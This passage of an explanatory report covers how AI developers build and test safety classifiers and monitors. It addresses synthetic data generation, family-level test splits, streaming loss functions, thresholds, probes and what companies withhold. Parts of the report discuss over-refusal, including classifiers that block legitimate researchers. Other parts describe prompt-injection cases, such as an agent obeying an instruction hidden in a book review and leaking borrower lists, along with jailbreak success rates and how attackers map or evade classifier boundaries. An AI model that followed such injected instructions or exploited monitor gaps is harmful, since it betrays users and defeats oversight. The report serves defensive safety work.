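A separate model labels each text without relying on the writer's instructions, and the pipeline discards the text if this label differs from the writer's. The pipeline repeats the check after translation, and a larger model then labels everything again. The final data for requests contains 935,405 examples in 133 languages. Both checking models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so they are less independent of each other than the writers are. Discarding every disagreement also tends to remove borderline texts, because models disagree about those most, and the classifier needs good examples of them. BARRED and HaloGuard try to repair such texts before discarding them.

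Ant Group also trains a separate small classifier for each broad type of risk. The negative examples are harmless texts that resemble the risk, ordinary harmless texts, and harmful texts of other types. The last group has the same purpose as the non-chemical crimes on the permitted side of Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, varies the situation instead of the writer. Its examples are trajectories, complete records of what an agent did and what its tools returned. For each trajectory, the pipeline independently picks one category from each of three dimensions: where the risk comes from (8 categories), how the agent fails (14) and what harm results (10), which gives 1,120 possible combinations. For a library agent, one combination might be a malicious instruction hidden in an online book review, acting without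 asking for confirmation, and a loss of privacy.

Before generating any text, the pipeline also decides whether the trajectory will end safely. A planning model designs the task and chooses where the risk appears, and other models write the user's request, the tools' output and the agent's responses. In the unsafe version of the library trajectory, the agent obeys the hidden instruction and sends out a list of borrowers. In a safe version, it notices the instruction and ignores it. Both versions contain an attack, so the classifier has to judge them by the agent's behaviour.

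*AgentDoG* reports that about 52% of its generated trajectories pass quality control. The rest have missing turns, unreadable tool calls, incoherent steps or content that doesn't match the chosen categories. Some mismatches probably arise because the categories are sampled independently, and not every source of risk leads naturally to every kind of harm. If awkward combinations fail more often, the filtered data will cover the 1,120 possible combinations less evenly than planned.

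Even the trajectories that pass can be hard to label. For its benchmark of 500 trajectories, the project had four models from different families judge whether each was safe. All four agreed on 273. Two human experts reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled any differences between them. People also checked a fifth of the unanimous cases and found no errors. Disagreement between unrelated models therefore seems useful for choosing which cases specialists should review, at least in subjects the models handle well.

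The two approaches add different kinds of variety. Seventy-four writers phrase a request in more ways than one writer would, but they all work from the same definitions. Combining three dimensions produces situations that no one listed individually, though a single generating model might describe them all in similar prose. A developer could use both approaches but would have more examples to check. Even then, the examples may not cover expert-level hazards.

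### One library rule, 10,800 examples

The library can now build its own training set. It uses HaloGuard's grid of 27 forms, combining three ways of asking, three levels of detail and three formats, and has a model write ten requests in each form for each prohibited subcategory. Unlike HaloGuard, it gives every request a twin.

| Step | Calculation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 4 subcategories × 27 forms × 10 requests | 1,080 |
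| A permitted twin for each | 1,080 × 2 | 2,160 |
| English and four other languages | 2,160 × 5 | 10,800 |

Four short lines in a list produce 10,800 labelled examples, not counting disguised versions or ordinary conversation. The examples cover only 1,080 separate ideas, so the total overstates their variety. Each idea has ten records: the prohibited request, its permitted counterpart, and both of these in four more languages.

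The library also needs test examples that the classifier hasn't seen in training. Setting aside a random tenth of the records would make the test unreliable, because each test record has nine relatives and on average about eight of them would end up in the training data. A classifier trained on the English question about the neighbour's loans is more likely to label the Spanish version correctly, so its score will be too high. Separating a record from its twin distorts the result less predictably. The classifier has been trained on nearly the same words with the opposite label, so the test partly measures what it remembers about the topic.

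HaloGuard's pipeline treats everything that descends from one idea as a family, including all disguised and translated versions, and puts the whole family in the same split. A search for duplicate text wouldn't find these relatives, because a translation has different words and a twin has a different meaning. A fixed calculation assigns each family to a split, so the same data always divides the same way. For the library, a tenth of the data is then 108 complete families, again 1,080 records, with no relatives in training.

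Even when families are kept together, the classifier will have trained on other requests from the same subcategory and in the same form as the test examples. Other developers hold out something larger. *AgentDoG* uses a separate set of 2,292 tools for its benchmark, none of which appear in the training data. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attack prompts that use disguises absent from their augmentation. The library would have to leave one of the four subcategories, with all 2,700 of its examples, out of training to find out how its classifier handles a kind of privacy breach that nobody listed.

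## What does a classifier learn from these examples, and which parts of the data matter?

Training adjusts a model until its scores fit the labels in a dataset like the library's. Sharma and colleagues trained their 2025 input and output classifiers on different tasks.

### The verdict as the next word

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier on the same task. They put the whole request into a template that describes what is prohibited and stops partway through the sentence that gives the verdict. The library's template might end with "This request is", and the model would learn from the examples to continue with "prohibited" or "permitted". The probability of "prohibited" can then serve as the score.

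The output classifier needs a score at every token, so it gets an extra layer called a value head. This layer multiplies the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The team tried both a value head and next-word prediction for each classifier, and next-word prediction was more accurate both times, especially for requests. One likely reason is that a value head starts with untrained weights, which can overfit. It also lacks a template that specifies what to look for. The team still chose the value head for answers because it made checking them as they appear simpler.

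The input classifier also learns a rule that isn't in the constitution. Sharma and colleagues trained it to block requests for encoded answers, whatever the subject, because their output classifier doesn't receive the request.

### One label for every token

Training the output classifier means minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

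- $t_{1:T}$ is the full answer, which has $T$ tokens, and $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens.
- $y$ is the label of the full answer: 1 for prohibited, 0 for permitted.
- $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, after $T'$ tokens, that the full answer is prohibited.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy. It equals $-\ln p$ for a prohibited answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a permitted one, so it is small when the estimate is close to the label and large when the classifier is confident and wrong.
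- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It discourages the model from fitting the labels at the expense of its general command of language, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Early in training, the estimate $p$ is the value head's score at the current token. By the end of training, it is the running maximum, the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, where the answer stops once a score passes the threshold and a lower score later can't restart it.

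The difference shows up in two invented answers from the library's chatbot, each four tokens long. The losses below leave out the next-token term.

| Answer | Scores | Loss from the scores | Running maximum | Loss from the running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Prohibited | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 6.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.8 |

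The classifier raises a false alarm at the second token of the permitted answer. With the running maximum, that mistake also counts at every later token, which is fair because the reader would have lost the rest of the answer. In the prohibited answer, the classifier detects the disclosure at the third token. The low score at the fourth token doesn't change the running maximum, and the system would never have shown that token.

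Training on the running maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two estimates:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_{T'}$ is the value head's weighted sum at token $T'$, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. The weight $\omega$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

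A classifier can score a full answer correctly and still react too late. To check for this, the team took about 10,000 answers to attack prompts, cut each one where the output classifier would have stopped it, and had a model judge the text before the cut. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have seen harmful content.

This loss still penalises low scores on a harmless opening. Suppose a prohibited answer and a permitted one both begin with the same harmless sentence about library cards. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, training pushes the score for that sentence towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss for the activation check in the 2026 system so that each token's weight grows exponentially with its score $z$. In the table's prohibited answer, the first two tokens would together get about 2% of the weight and the third 95%. The false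 alarm in the permitted answer would get 92%, so training still penalises it heavily. Cunningham and colleagues also average $z$ over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd token from flagging an answer. In their comparison, the activation check missed fewer attacks when trained with this loss than with the gradual move to the running maximum, but they did not test the loss on a full output classifier.

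### Thresholds and the automated test

Sharma and colleagues chose the two classifiers' thresholds together to catch the most attack prompts within three limits on false positives. The limits were 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% on single questions from WildChat, and 5 extra points on OR-Bench, a public set of requests that test for excessive refusals. These limits apply to the whole system, so a stricter input classifier means the output classifier can add fewer false positives.

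The team tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on attack prompts built around ten questions, using disguises absent from the training data. A model graded each answer against a checklist of topics that a helpful-only model's answers usually contain. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least two topics and about a quarter of the usual number. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions.

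For comparison, the team used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the classifier without any extra training. They gave it instructions alone, instructions with room to reason, or 32 labelled examples. All three versions let more attacks through, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more than the trained classifiers, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smaller model therefore learned something from the training data that the larger one did not get from written instructions.

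Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes the increase as not statistically significant, probably because the test compared two overall refusal rates, each with its own margin of error. If the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the unguarded model would have answered, the increase is real and is between 0.2 and 0.6 points, allowing only for sampling error. The increase was larger for conversations about chemistry.

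Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's list prices to estimate the 23.7% rise in computing cost. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai conversations, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the output about 600. The input classifier therefore processes about 32 times as much text as the output classifier and accounts for nearly all of the extra cost.

When the team applied the improved method to CBRN weapons, the wider field that the prototype had covered, the refusal rate fell from about 44% to about 1.74%, and fewer of the outside testers' prompts got through. This comparison favours the successor, because the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the new training data, because the team switched to a different base model and reset the thresholds as well as expanding the permitted categories, the augmentation and the amount of data.

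Anthropic's models wrote the training data, the checklists and many of the attacks, and then graded the answers. A test like this is good for comparing two versions of a classifier, because it uses the same prompts for both. The 4.4% figure is much harder to interpret on its own, because it describes one collection of attacks on ten questions, and another collection would give a different figure. Anthropic also chose the thresholds using its own attack prompts, but this probably matters less, because two thresholds can't be fitted very closely to thousands of prompts.

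Testing a classifier on attacks with unfamiliar disguises can easily mislead. In one result, the output classifier did better on these attacks than on those with familiar disguises. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. The disguises were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced may have resembled the output classifier's training data. Many of these attacks also made the guarded model answer badly, and the garbled answers may have looked suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

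### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, researchers change one part of the training setup, retrain the model and measure the difference. Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations and published most of the results as charts, without exact numbers.

The team tested classifiers of five sizes. At a fixed false-positive rate, recall rose with classifier size and with the amount of training data. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar disguises. Adding more kinds of augmentation generally helped too. The team ran that experiment on a quarter of the usual data, so the gain apparently came from variety rather than volume.

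Including the data generated from the permitted categories improved robustness by over 40%, even though both versions of the classifier had trained on the same pool of ordinary harmless text. Permitted examples help a classifier catch attacks because there is a limit on false positives. If the library's classifier was never trained on a permitted question about a neighbour's loans, it will give such questions high scores. The library then has to raise the threshold to stop blocking them, which lets through prohibited requests with middling scores.

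The team also removed the constitution's three lists of permitted content one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, particularly the output classifier, but no single list mattered most for both classifiers. Permitted examples, including those about gardening and game theory, seem to help a classifier recognise content about chemical weapons.

A base model, which has been through pretraining only, was a better starting point for the classifier than the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues think refusal training teaches a model a broader definition of harm that conflicts with the constitution's. In the library's case, a model trained to protect all personal data might block a reader who asks about her own loans. But a version trained further to be helpful regardless of harm also did worse than the base model, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. Later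 training of any kind may make a model harder to adapt.

Automated red teaming improved the CBRN classifiers, but the team dropped it from the chemical-weapons classifiers. The red-teaming data consisted of generated attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, added for balance. In early experiments with the chemical-weapons constitution, the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the constitution's prohibited categories, which made the labels noisy.

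The attacks also needed checking, because many produced harmful text that did not answer the original question, and training on them lowered performance. The team solved this by keeping only attacks whose answers overlapped with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. When the team used red-teaming data, it generally made up less than 2% of the training set, so a small number of bad examples can evidently lower performance noticeably.

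A boundary example helps or hurts depending on whether its label is right. Astroware fills almost half of HaloGuard's training set with permitted texts close to a hazard, and it puts its labels through several checks. Sharma and colleagues seem to contradict this approach when they conclude that harmless red-teaming questions should stay away from the boundary. But the dropped questions were a by-product of attack generation and were not written with the chemical-weapons boundary in mind. The ablation is therefore better evidence against careless labels than against boundary examples.

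### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifiers much more than the data. Their exchange classifier required no new kind of training example, because an input classifier trained in the usual way worked when they gave it the model's answer as well as the prompt.

An exchange classifier costs more because a larger model reads every answer. To reduce the cost, the team first put a small exchange classifier in front of a bigger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because suspicious exchanges go to the second classifier instead of being refused outright. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the two-stage system's cost, which made it the obvious part to replace.

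The replacement is a linear probe, a set of learned weights applied to activations that the guarded model already computes. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then blocks or allows each of those exchanges based on a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's score.

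The team compared four systems on cost and refusals:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 test, which used the chemical-weapons classifiers and a different guarded model. Compared with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, the final system refuses about a third fewer harmless queries, though slightly more than the two intermediate systems. The reported saving in computation is better supported. If the 2025 system added 23.7% to computation and the final system adds 3.5% as much, the final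 system adds about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic gives for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The final system also did best in human red teaming.

In these experiments, using more than a quarter of the training set did not improve the probe, whereas the full classifiers of 2025 had kept improving with more data. A probe can only reweight what the guarded model already represents, so it probably stops improving sooner. Replacing the pipeline's yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a larger trained classifier also made little difference. That doesn't prove the original labels were accurate, because the larger classifier had presumably learned from similar synthetic data and could repeat that data's errors.

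The probe and the separate classifier trained on the same distribution of examples but made fairly different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. None of the exchanges came from testers whose work was used in the training data, but the team chose the weights for each combination using the test set. What a classifier learns therefore depends on what it takes as input as well as on its training examples. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

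In the earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Retraining the guarded model's final layer worked better, beating a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

Anthropic says that improving the training data could bring further gains. It suggests using automated red teaming to generate better examples and writing targeted examples that teach the classifier exactly where the boundary lies. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest making the data more representative of production traffic. Neither account reports an experiment that tests these proposals.

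### Other uses for the labels

Labelled requests and answers can also train the model that the classifier guards. A developer could pair the prohibited requests with refusals and the permitted ones with ordinary answers. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler version in early experiments, training a model to stop giving harmful answers to attacks that had worked. The training did not generalize reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to programming code, which was partly why they turned to separate classifiers. They don't report trying it with a full set of matching permitted requests, which might have worked better.

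A classifier can also remove dangerous text before a model trains on it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier of the 2025 type to score every document in a pretraining set at Anthropic. They deleted documents that scored above a threshold, added others to restore the original number, and trained a model from scratch. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

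Chen and colleagues compared several filters on synthetic documents to choose one. A large model with written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small trained classifier at 0.94. But on real pretraining documents, adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions do.

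The design of the synthetic test may also have contributed. Its harmless documents were answers to ordinary science exam questions, and its harmful ones were answers to questions from the weapons test. A filter could separate most of these by topic alone, without learning to tell general information from dangerous information. A gap of 0.02 on this test is therefore weak evidence of which filter will work better on real text.

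Researchers outside the large AI companies have used synthetic labels in the same way. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter that starts with a list of blocked terms and passes about 90% of documents. Documents with two or more blocked terms go to a small classifier, which the team trained on scientific papers and on text written by Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. In the conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering builds safeguards that are hard to tamper with. Such safeguards matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a separate classifier.

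Filters can also work on parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens to keep models from learning medicine. Models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine from the filtered data, and the effect grew with model size. The token scores of a 2025 output classifier would not suit this purpose directly, because each score predicts the label of the whole answer. A harmless sentence that usually precedes a prohibited one can get a high score, and a filter that relied on the score would delete it.

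## What do developers publish about this data, and why do they withhold the rest?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish many test results for their weapons classifiers, and both describe the categories behind them at least in outline. They release much less about the training data. The table compares the two companies. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so it can't show what is normal across the industry. Anthropic's column combines its papers and reports from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's column covers the biology safeguards in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.)

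| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Category definitions | Full list for chemical weapons; three broad groups for the biology classifiers | Summary of the main parts of the biology taxonomy |
| Generation method | Main steps, minus some details | Not described |
| Generating model | "Helpful-only" model | Not described |
| Amount of data | Relative amounts, in a scaling experiment | Not described |
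| Examples | Illustrations of scored and graded answers | Kinds of request, in a few words |
| Thresholds | Rule for choosing them, with limits on false positives | At least 95% recall for one of two monitors |
| Test sets | Sources and some sizes | Sources, and who labelled one of them |
| Error rates | Successful attacks, block rates, refusals on live traffic | Recall and precision of both monitors |

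### What Anthropic printed and what it deployed

Anthropic's published constitution covers only chemical weapons. But the classifiers that the company deployed in May 2025 to guard Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A biologist whose request was blocked therefore could not have found the relevant rule in the published constitution.

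For the deployed classifiers, Anthropic describes three groups of uses: prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be permissible but also matter to its threat models, its accounts of how someone might cause harm. A model generated requests and answers for all three. Anthropic doesn't explain in that description how it labels the third group, where most disagreements with researchers would probably arise.

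Sharma and colleagues say one advantage of a constitution is that people can read its categories to understand what a classifier is supposed to do. Only insiders can do this as long as the deployed list stays private. The team published the full prompt templates for its classifiers but left out some details of the overall approach "to preserve system security".

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says it cut passages that contain proprietary information, could help attackers, or describe preliminary analyses that may still change. It also keeps its threat models internal.

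The report does include block rates for the biology classifiers, which blocked 64.6% of the prompts or resulting answers from WMDP and 72.3% from VCT, two public tests of knowledge related to weapons and virology. Anthropic didn't aim for 100% because the creators of both tests had left out the most hazardous questions. For prompts from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning, the block rate was 100%. Outsiders can't inspect those prompts, which probably include the kinds of questions the public tests omit.

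### OpenAI's biology taxonomy and monitors

OpenAI built its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company worked with outside biosecurity experts to map the stages of a weapons effort and look for critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop or greatly slow an attacker, many kinds of attacker would need it, and AI would be central to completing it.

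The hazard taxonomy that came out of this work has three main parts:

- **Biological weaponization** is help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** is help that would significantly advance practical work with a self-replicating biological agent, including work on vaccines and medicines.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general scientific explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

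OpenAI trained the guarded model to refuse all weaponization requests and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The company uses the same taxonomy to monitor conversations and find accounts for its staff to review.

OpenAI's system uses two monitors to scan users' messages, calls to external tools, and final answers. A fast topical classifier decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, a model that works through a problem before answering, decides which part of the taxonomy the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. Like Anthropic's 2026 system, OpenAI's runs a fast check on everything and a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. But OpenAI's first check sorts by subject instead of harm and leaves the reasoning monitor to identify dangerous help, so harmless biology texts could supply much of the first check's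 training data.

| Monitor | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual use among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If both recall figures applied to the same traffic, and the monitors' mistakes were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of prohibited content. The actual figure could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the monitors on different material. The topical classifier's test resembled production traffic and had synthetic labels. The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately hard, and included successful attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example in that test by hand and checked their judgements against one another.

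The card's section on safeguards is a public summary. A fuller internal report contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including information that attackers could use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal version when it judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI has since changed the system. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers on two of the family's three models. These classifiers can interrupt an unsafe answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreak testing and cyber safeguards but not the biology taxonomy or any classifier's training data. It refers readers to the full system card for more.

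OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company built one set of attack prompts. Other models wrote them, and half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The prompts test the guarded model without its classifiers, but this kind of disclosure is useful for classifiers too, because it lets readers judge how far the test differs from the training data without seeing the prompts.

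### Dangerous answers and the location of the boundary

The best reason to withhold examples is that the prohibited answers may be dangerous. Someone could use them as instructions, or train an open-weight model on them to give similar answers.

Until specialists have read the answers, it makes sense to treat the whole set as hazardous, especially since nobody can take back an answer once it is public. The language model that wrote them may have got much of the science wrong, but a developer can't know which answers are wrong without that review, and a set of mostly wrong answers would also be poor training data.

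This argument doesn't apply to the permitted examples, which should be harmless if their labels are right. The reason to withhold them is that they reveal where the boundary between allowed and blocked requests lies. Suppose the library from the earlier examples published its paired requests about borrowers' records. A nosy neighbour would find the harmless request in each pair more useful, because it would show him a question the chatbot answers and how close that question comes to a forbidden one.

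With the whole dataset, an attacker could also train a copy of the classifier and test attacks on it in private. That would undermine a safeguard that depends on seeing the attempts. OpenAI expects misuse to involve persistent probing over weeks or months, and it scans conversations for this and bans offenders. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, also treats the need for repeated questions as making detection feasible. Keeping the exact limits of what the classifier blocks secret helps because attackers then have to look for them where the company can see the attempts.

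Secrecy alone is weak protection, though. Anyone with an account can learn something about where a classifier draws the line by seeing which requests it blocks, and determined attackers can spread their requests over several accounts. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, and a classifier that stopped working once people knew its categories would fail by that standard. In Anthropic's own testing, Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to the outside testers and, for most of the programme, told them which answers from a first attempt had succeeded. Training examples would have helped the testers more than a description of the design, so the results don't show that the examples would be safe to publish.

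If attackers learn to evade a classifier, its developer can retrain it. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from previous red teaming, which it split by date. It had a model write variations on attacks from the earlier half, then trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deployment could add days.

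A leak about the boundary is therefore less serious than a leak of hazardous answers. A developer can repair at least some of the damage from a boundary leak by retraining, but can do nothing about hazardous information that people have already copied. In the same experiment, however, retraining raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Another reason Anthropic keeps its threat models private is that describing them might encourage someone to attempt misuse. The same concern applies to detailed categories, since they show which scenarios worry the company's experts. OpenAI published more about its threat model, including two general routes to harm and its test for a critical step. The companies seem to disagree about how much an outline reveals, and neither offers evidence about this.

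### Trade secrets, contracts and privacy

A good training set takes money and experience to produce, and competitors who obtained one could get by with less of both. The proprietary information Anthropic refers to may include such data, but the company doesn't list the redacted passages by type.

The commercial argument for withholding data is weaker for safety data than for most products, because the public benefits when a competitor's classifier improves. Anthropic partly accepts this argument for openness: it published a method that competitors could copy, and in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, it notes with approval that other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. A company can reasonably charge for a classifier or keep its data from rivals, but those interests don't justify withholding the data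 from an independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

Legal and contractual limits apply most clearly to the parts of a dataset that are not synthetic. Anthropic's contracts with the suppliers of its harmless conversations may restrict publication, and privacy concerns limit the release of real user traffic, as they did with OpenAI's 2022 test set. Classified information is subject to even stricter rules. Anthropic also documents how its safeguards work in other companies' computing environments, but keeps that documentation internal "for confidentiality reasons".

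None of this obviously prevents a company from releasing text that its own model generated from its own list of hazard categories. If a pipeline imitates real prompts, as HaloGuard's does, the developer would first have to check that the generated text contains no private details from those prompts.

### Researchers who get blocked

Readers need to know how a developer defines "prohibited" to interpret its monitor's error rate. OpenAI's taxonomy, for example, includes work on vaccines and medicines under high-risk dual use. If the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's request for detailed help, an evaluation based on those labels would count the block as correct, even though the researcher had a legitimate purpose. A low false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean that the monitor blocks few legitimate researchers.

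Anthropic reports that its 2026 system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, but most users never ask about advanced biology, so this average can hide a higher rate among specialists. The 17.9% and 21.5% figures from the retraining experiment suggest how much more often specialists might be blocked. They can't be compared directly with the rate on live traffic, because they come from an earlier classifier and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that differ from those a working biologist asks. A current false-positive rate for professional biology conversations would be much more useful to researchers than another average over all users.

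Both companies offer some researchers a way around the restrictions. Anthropic exempts organisations from certain classifier actions if it has an established relationship with them and has checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of compliance. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building a programme to give vetted biodefence and life-science customers detailed answers on dual-use topics, while still blocking weaponization. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic released one model in September 2026 in two forms with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1. These arrangements suit established institutions better than students or independent scientists.

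OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 can hinder harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model. The retry may produce an answer, but it does not explain why the safeguards intervened. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two researchers could therefore ask the same question and get different results, and a complete list of categories would not explain the difference.

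Developers could give blocked users a short explanation without revealing much. OpenAI's reasoning monitor already assigns responses to parts of the taxonomy, so the system could tell a blocked user that the answer fell under high-risk dual use and explain how to appeal or apply for access. An attacker would learn a little from each message, but would have to keep triggering the monitor to learn more. Telling users which sentence caused the block would be much riskier, because an attacker could change that sentence and try again.

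### The weaker case for hiding categories, counts and error rates

Publishing broad categories gives attackers little help, since most people would guess that a biology classifier blocks weapons work and allows textbook explanations. Both companies have published outlines at roughly that level. The case for secrecy is stronger for more specific rulings. A list of harmless-looking questions that only specialists find suspicious could be as sensitive as the training examples.

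A total number of examples reveals even less. HaloGuard's developer has published how many records, categories and subcategories its data contains, although the data covers CBRN weapons. Academic teams that work with less dangerous material often publish more. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) print the prompts for their generating model, dataset statistics and sample records, and they plan a public release. They started from 1,000 cases in existing safety datasets, so publishing carried much less risk. Counts for each narrow weapons category are riskier to publish, because a very small count might show an attacker where the classifier has had little training.

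Without the size and make-up of a test set, published error rates can be hard to interpret. The reasoning monitor's 64.7% precision means that about 35% of its flags were wrong. A blocked user would care more about the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many of the test examples were prohibited:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

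Here $\pi$ is the share of prohibited examples in the test. OpenAI doesn't give this share alongside the results, and the same published figures fit very different monitors:

| Prohibited share of the test (assumed) | Resulting false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% |

Anthropic's 100% block rate on its internal trial is similarly hard to interpret, because the company doesn't say how many prompts it used. With 30 independent prompts and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300, the limit would be about 1%. Publishing the number of prompts would make the result far more informative and probably wouldn't help an attacker.

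Very specific error rates are sensitive. If a developer published a table showing that its classifier misses a particular kind of weapons request half the time, attackers would know where to concentrate. Developers could publish overall rates, with the size and composition of each test, and show the detailed breakdown to outside reviewers under confidentiality. They would also need to date the figures, since a classifier that takes less than an hour to retrain may soon differ from the one they tested.

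Reviewers would need access to a sample of the examples as well. They can't tell from overall error rates whether the training data and the test share the same misunderstanding, which could happen if one model wrote both. Specialists could look for such errors in a secure setting, much as the NNSA checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier. This would address the main objection to secrecy without making the examples public. Everyone else would still have to trust the reviewers, so it works best if the developer doesn't choose them alone and they are free to publish their conclusions.

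### Who can see the data inside a company?

The security measures that Anthropic and OpenAI describe mostly protect models. Anthropic's May 2025 protections for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) limit how much data can leave its network, control which software staff computers may run, and require two people to approve certain actions. OpenAI mentions extra controls against theft of a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. It also added encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of GPT-6 Astra.

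These measures would protect classifier data indirectly. Anyone who had both the helpful-only model and the constitution could generate a similar dataset, so restricting access to the data would achieve little if the model were easy to steal. But outsiders can't learn from rules about model weights which employees or contractors may read the generated answers, whether the company stores prohibited answers separately from permitted ones, or when it deletes them. Anthropic mentions limits on how long it can keep information for its offline monitoring, which looks for harmful interactions after the fact, but those limits concern users' conversations rather than synthetic examples.

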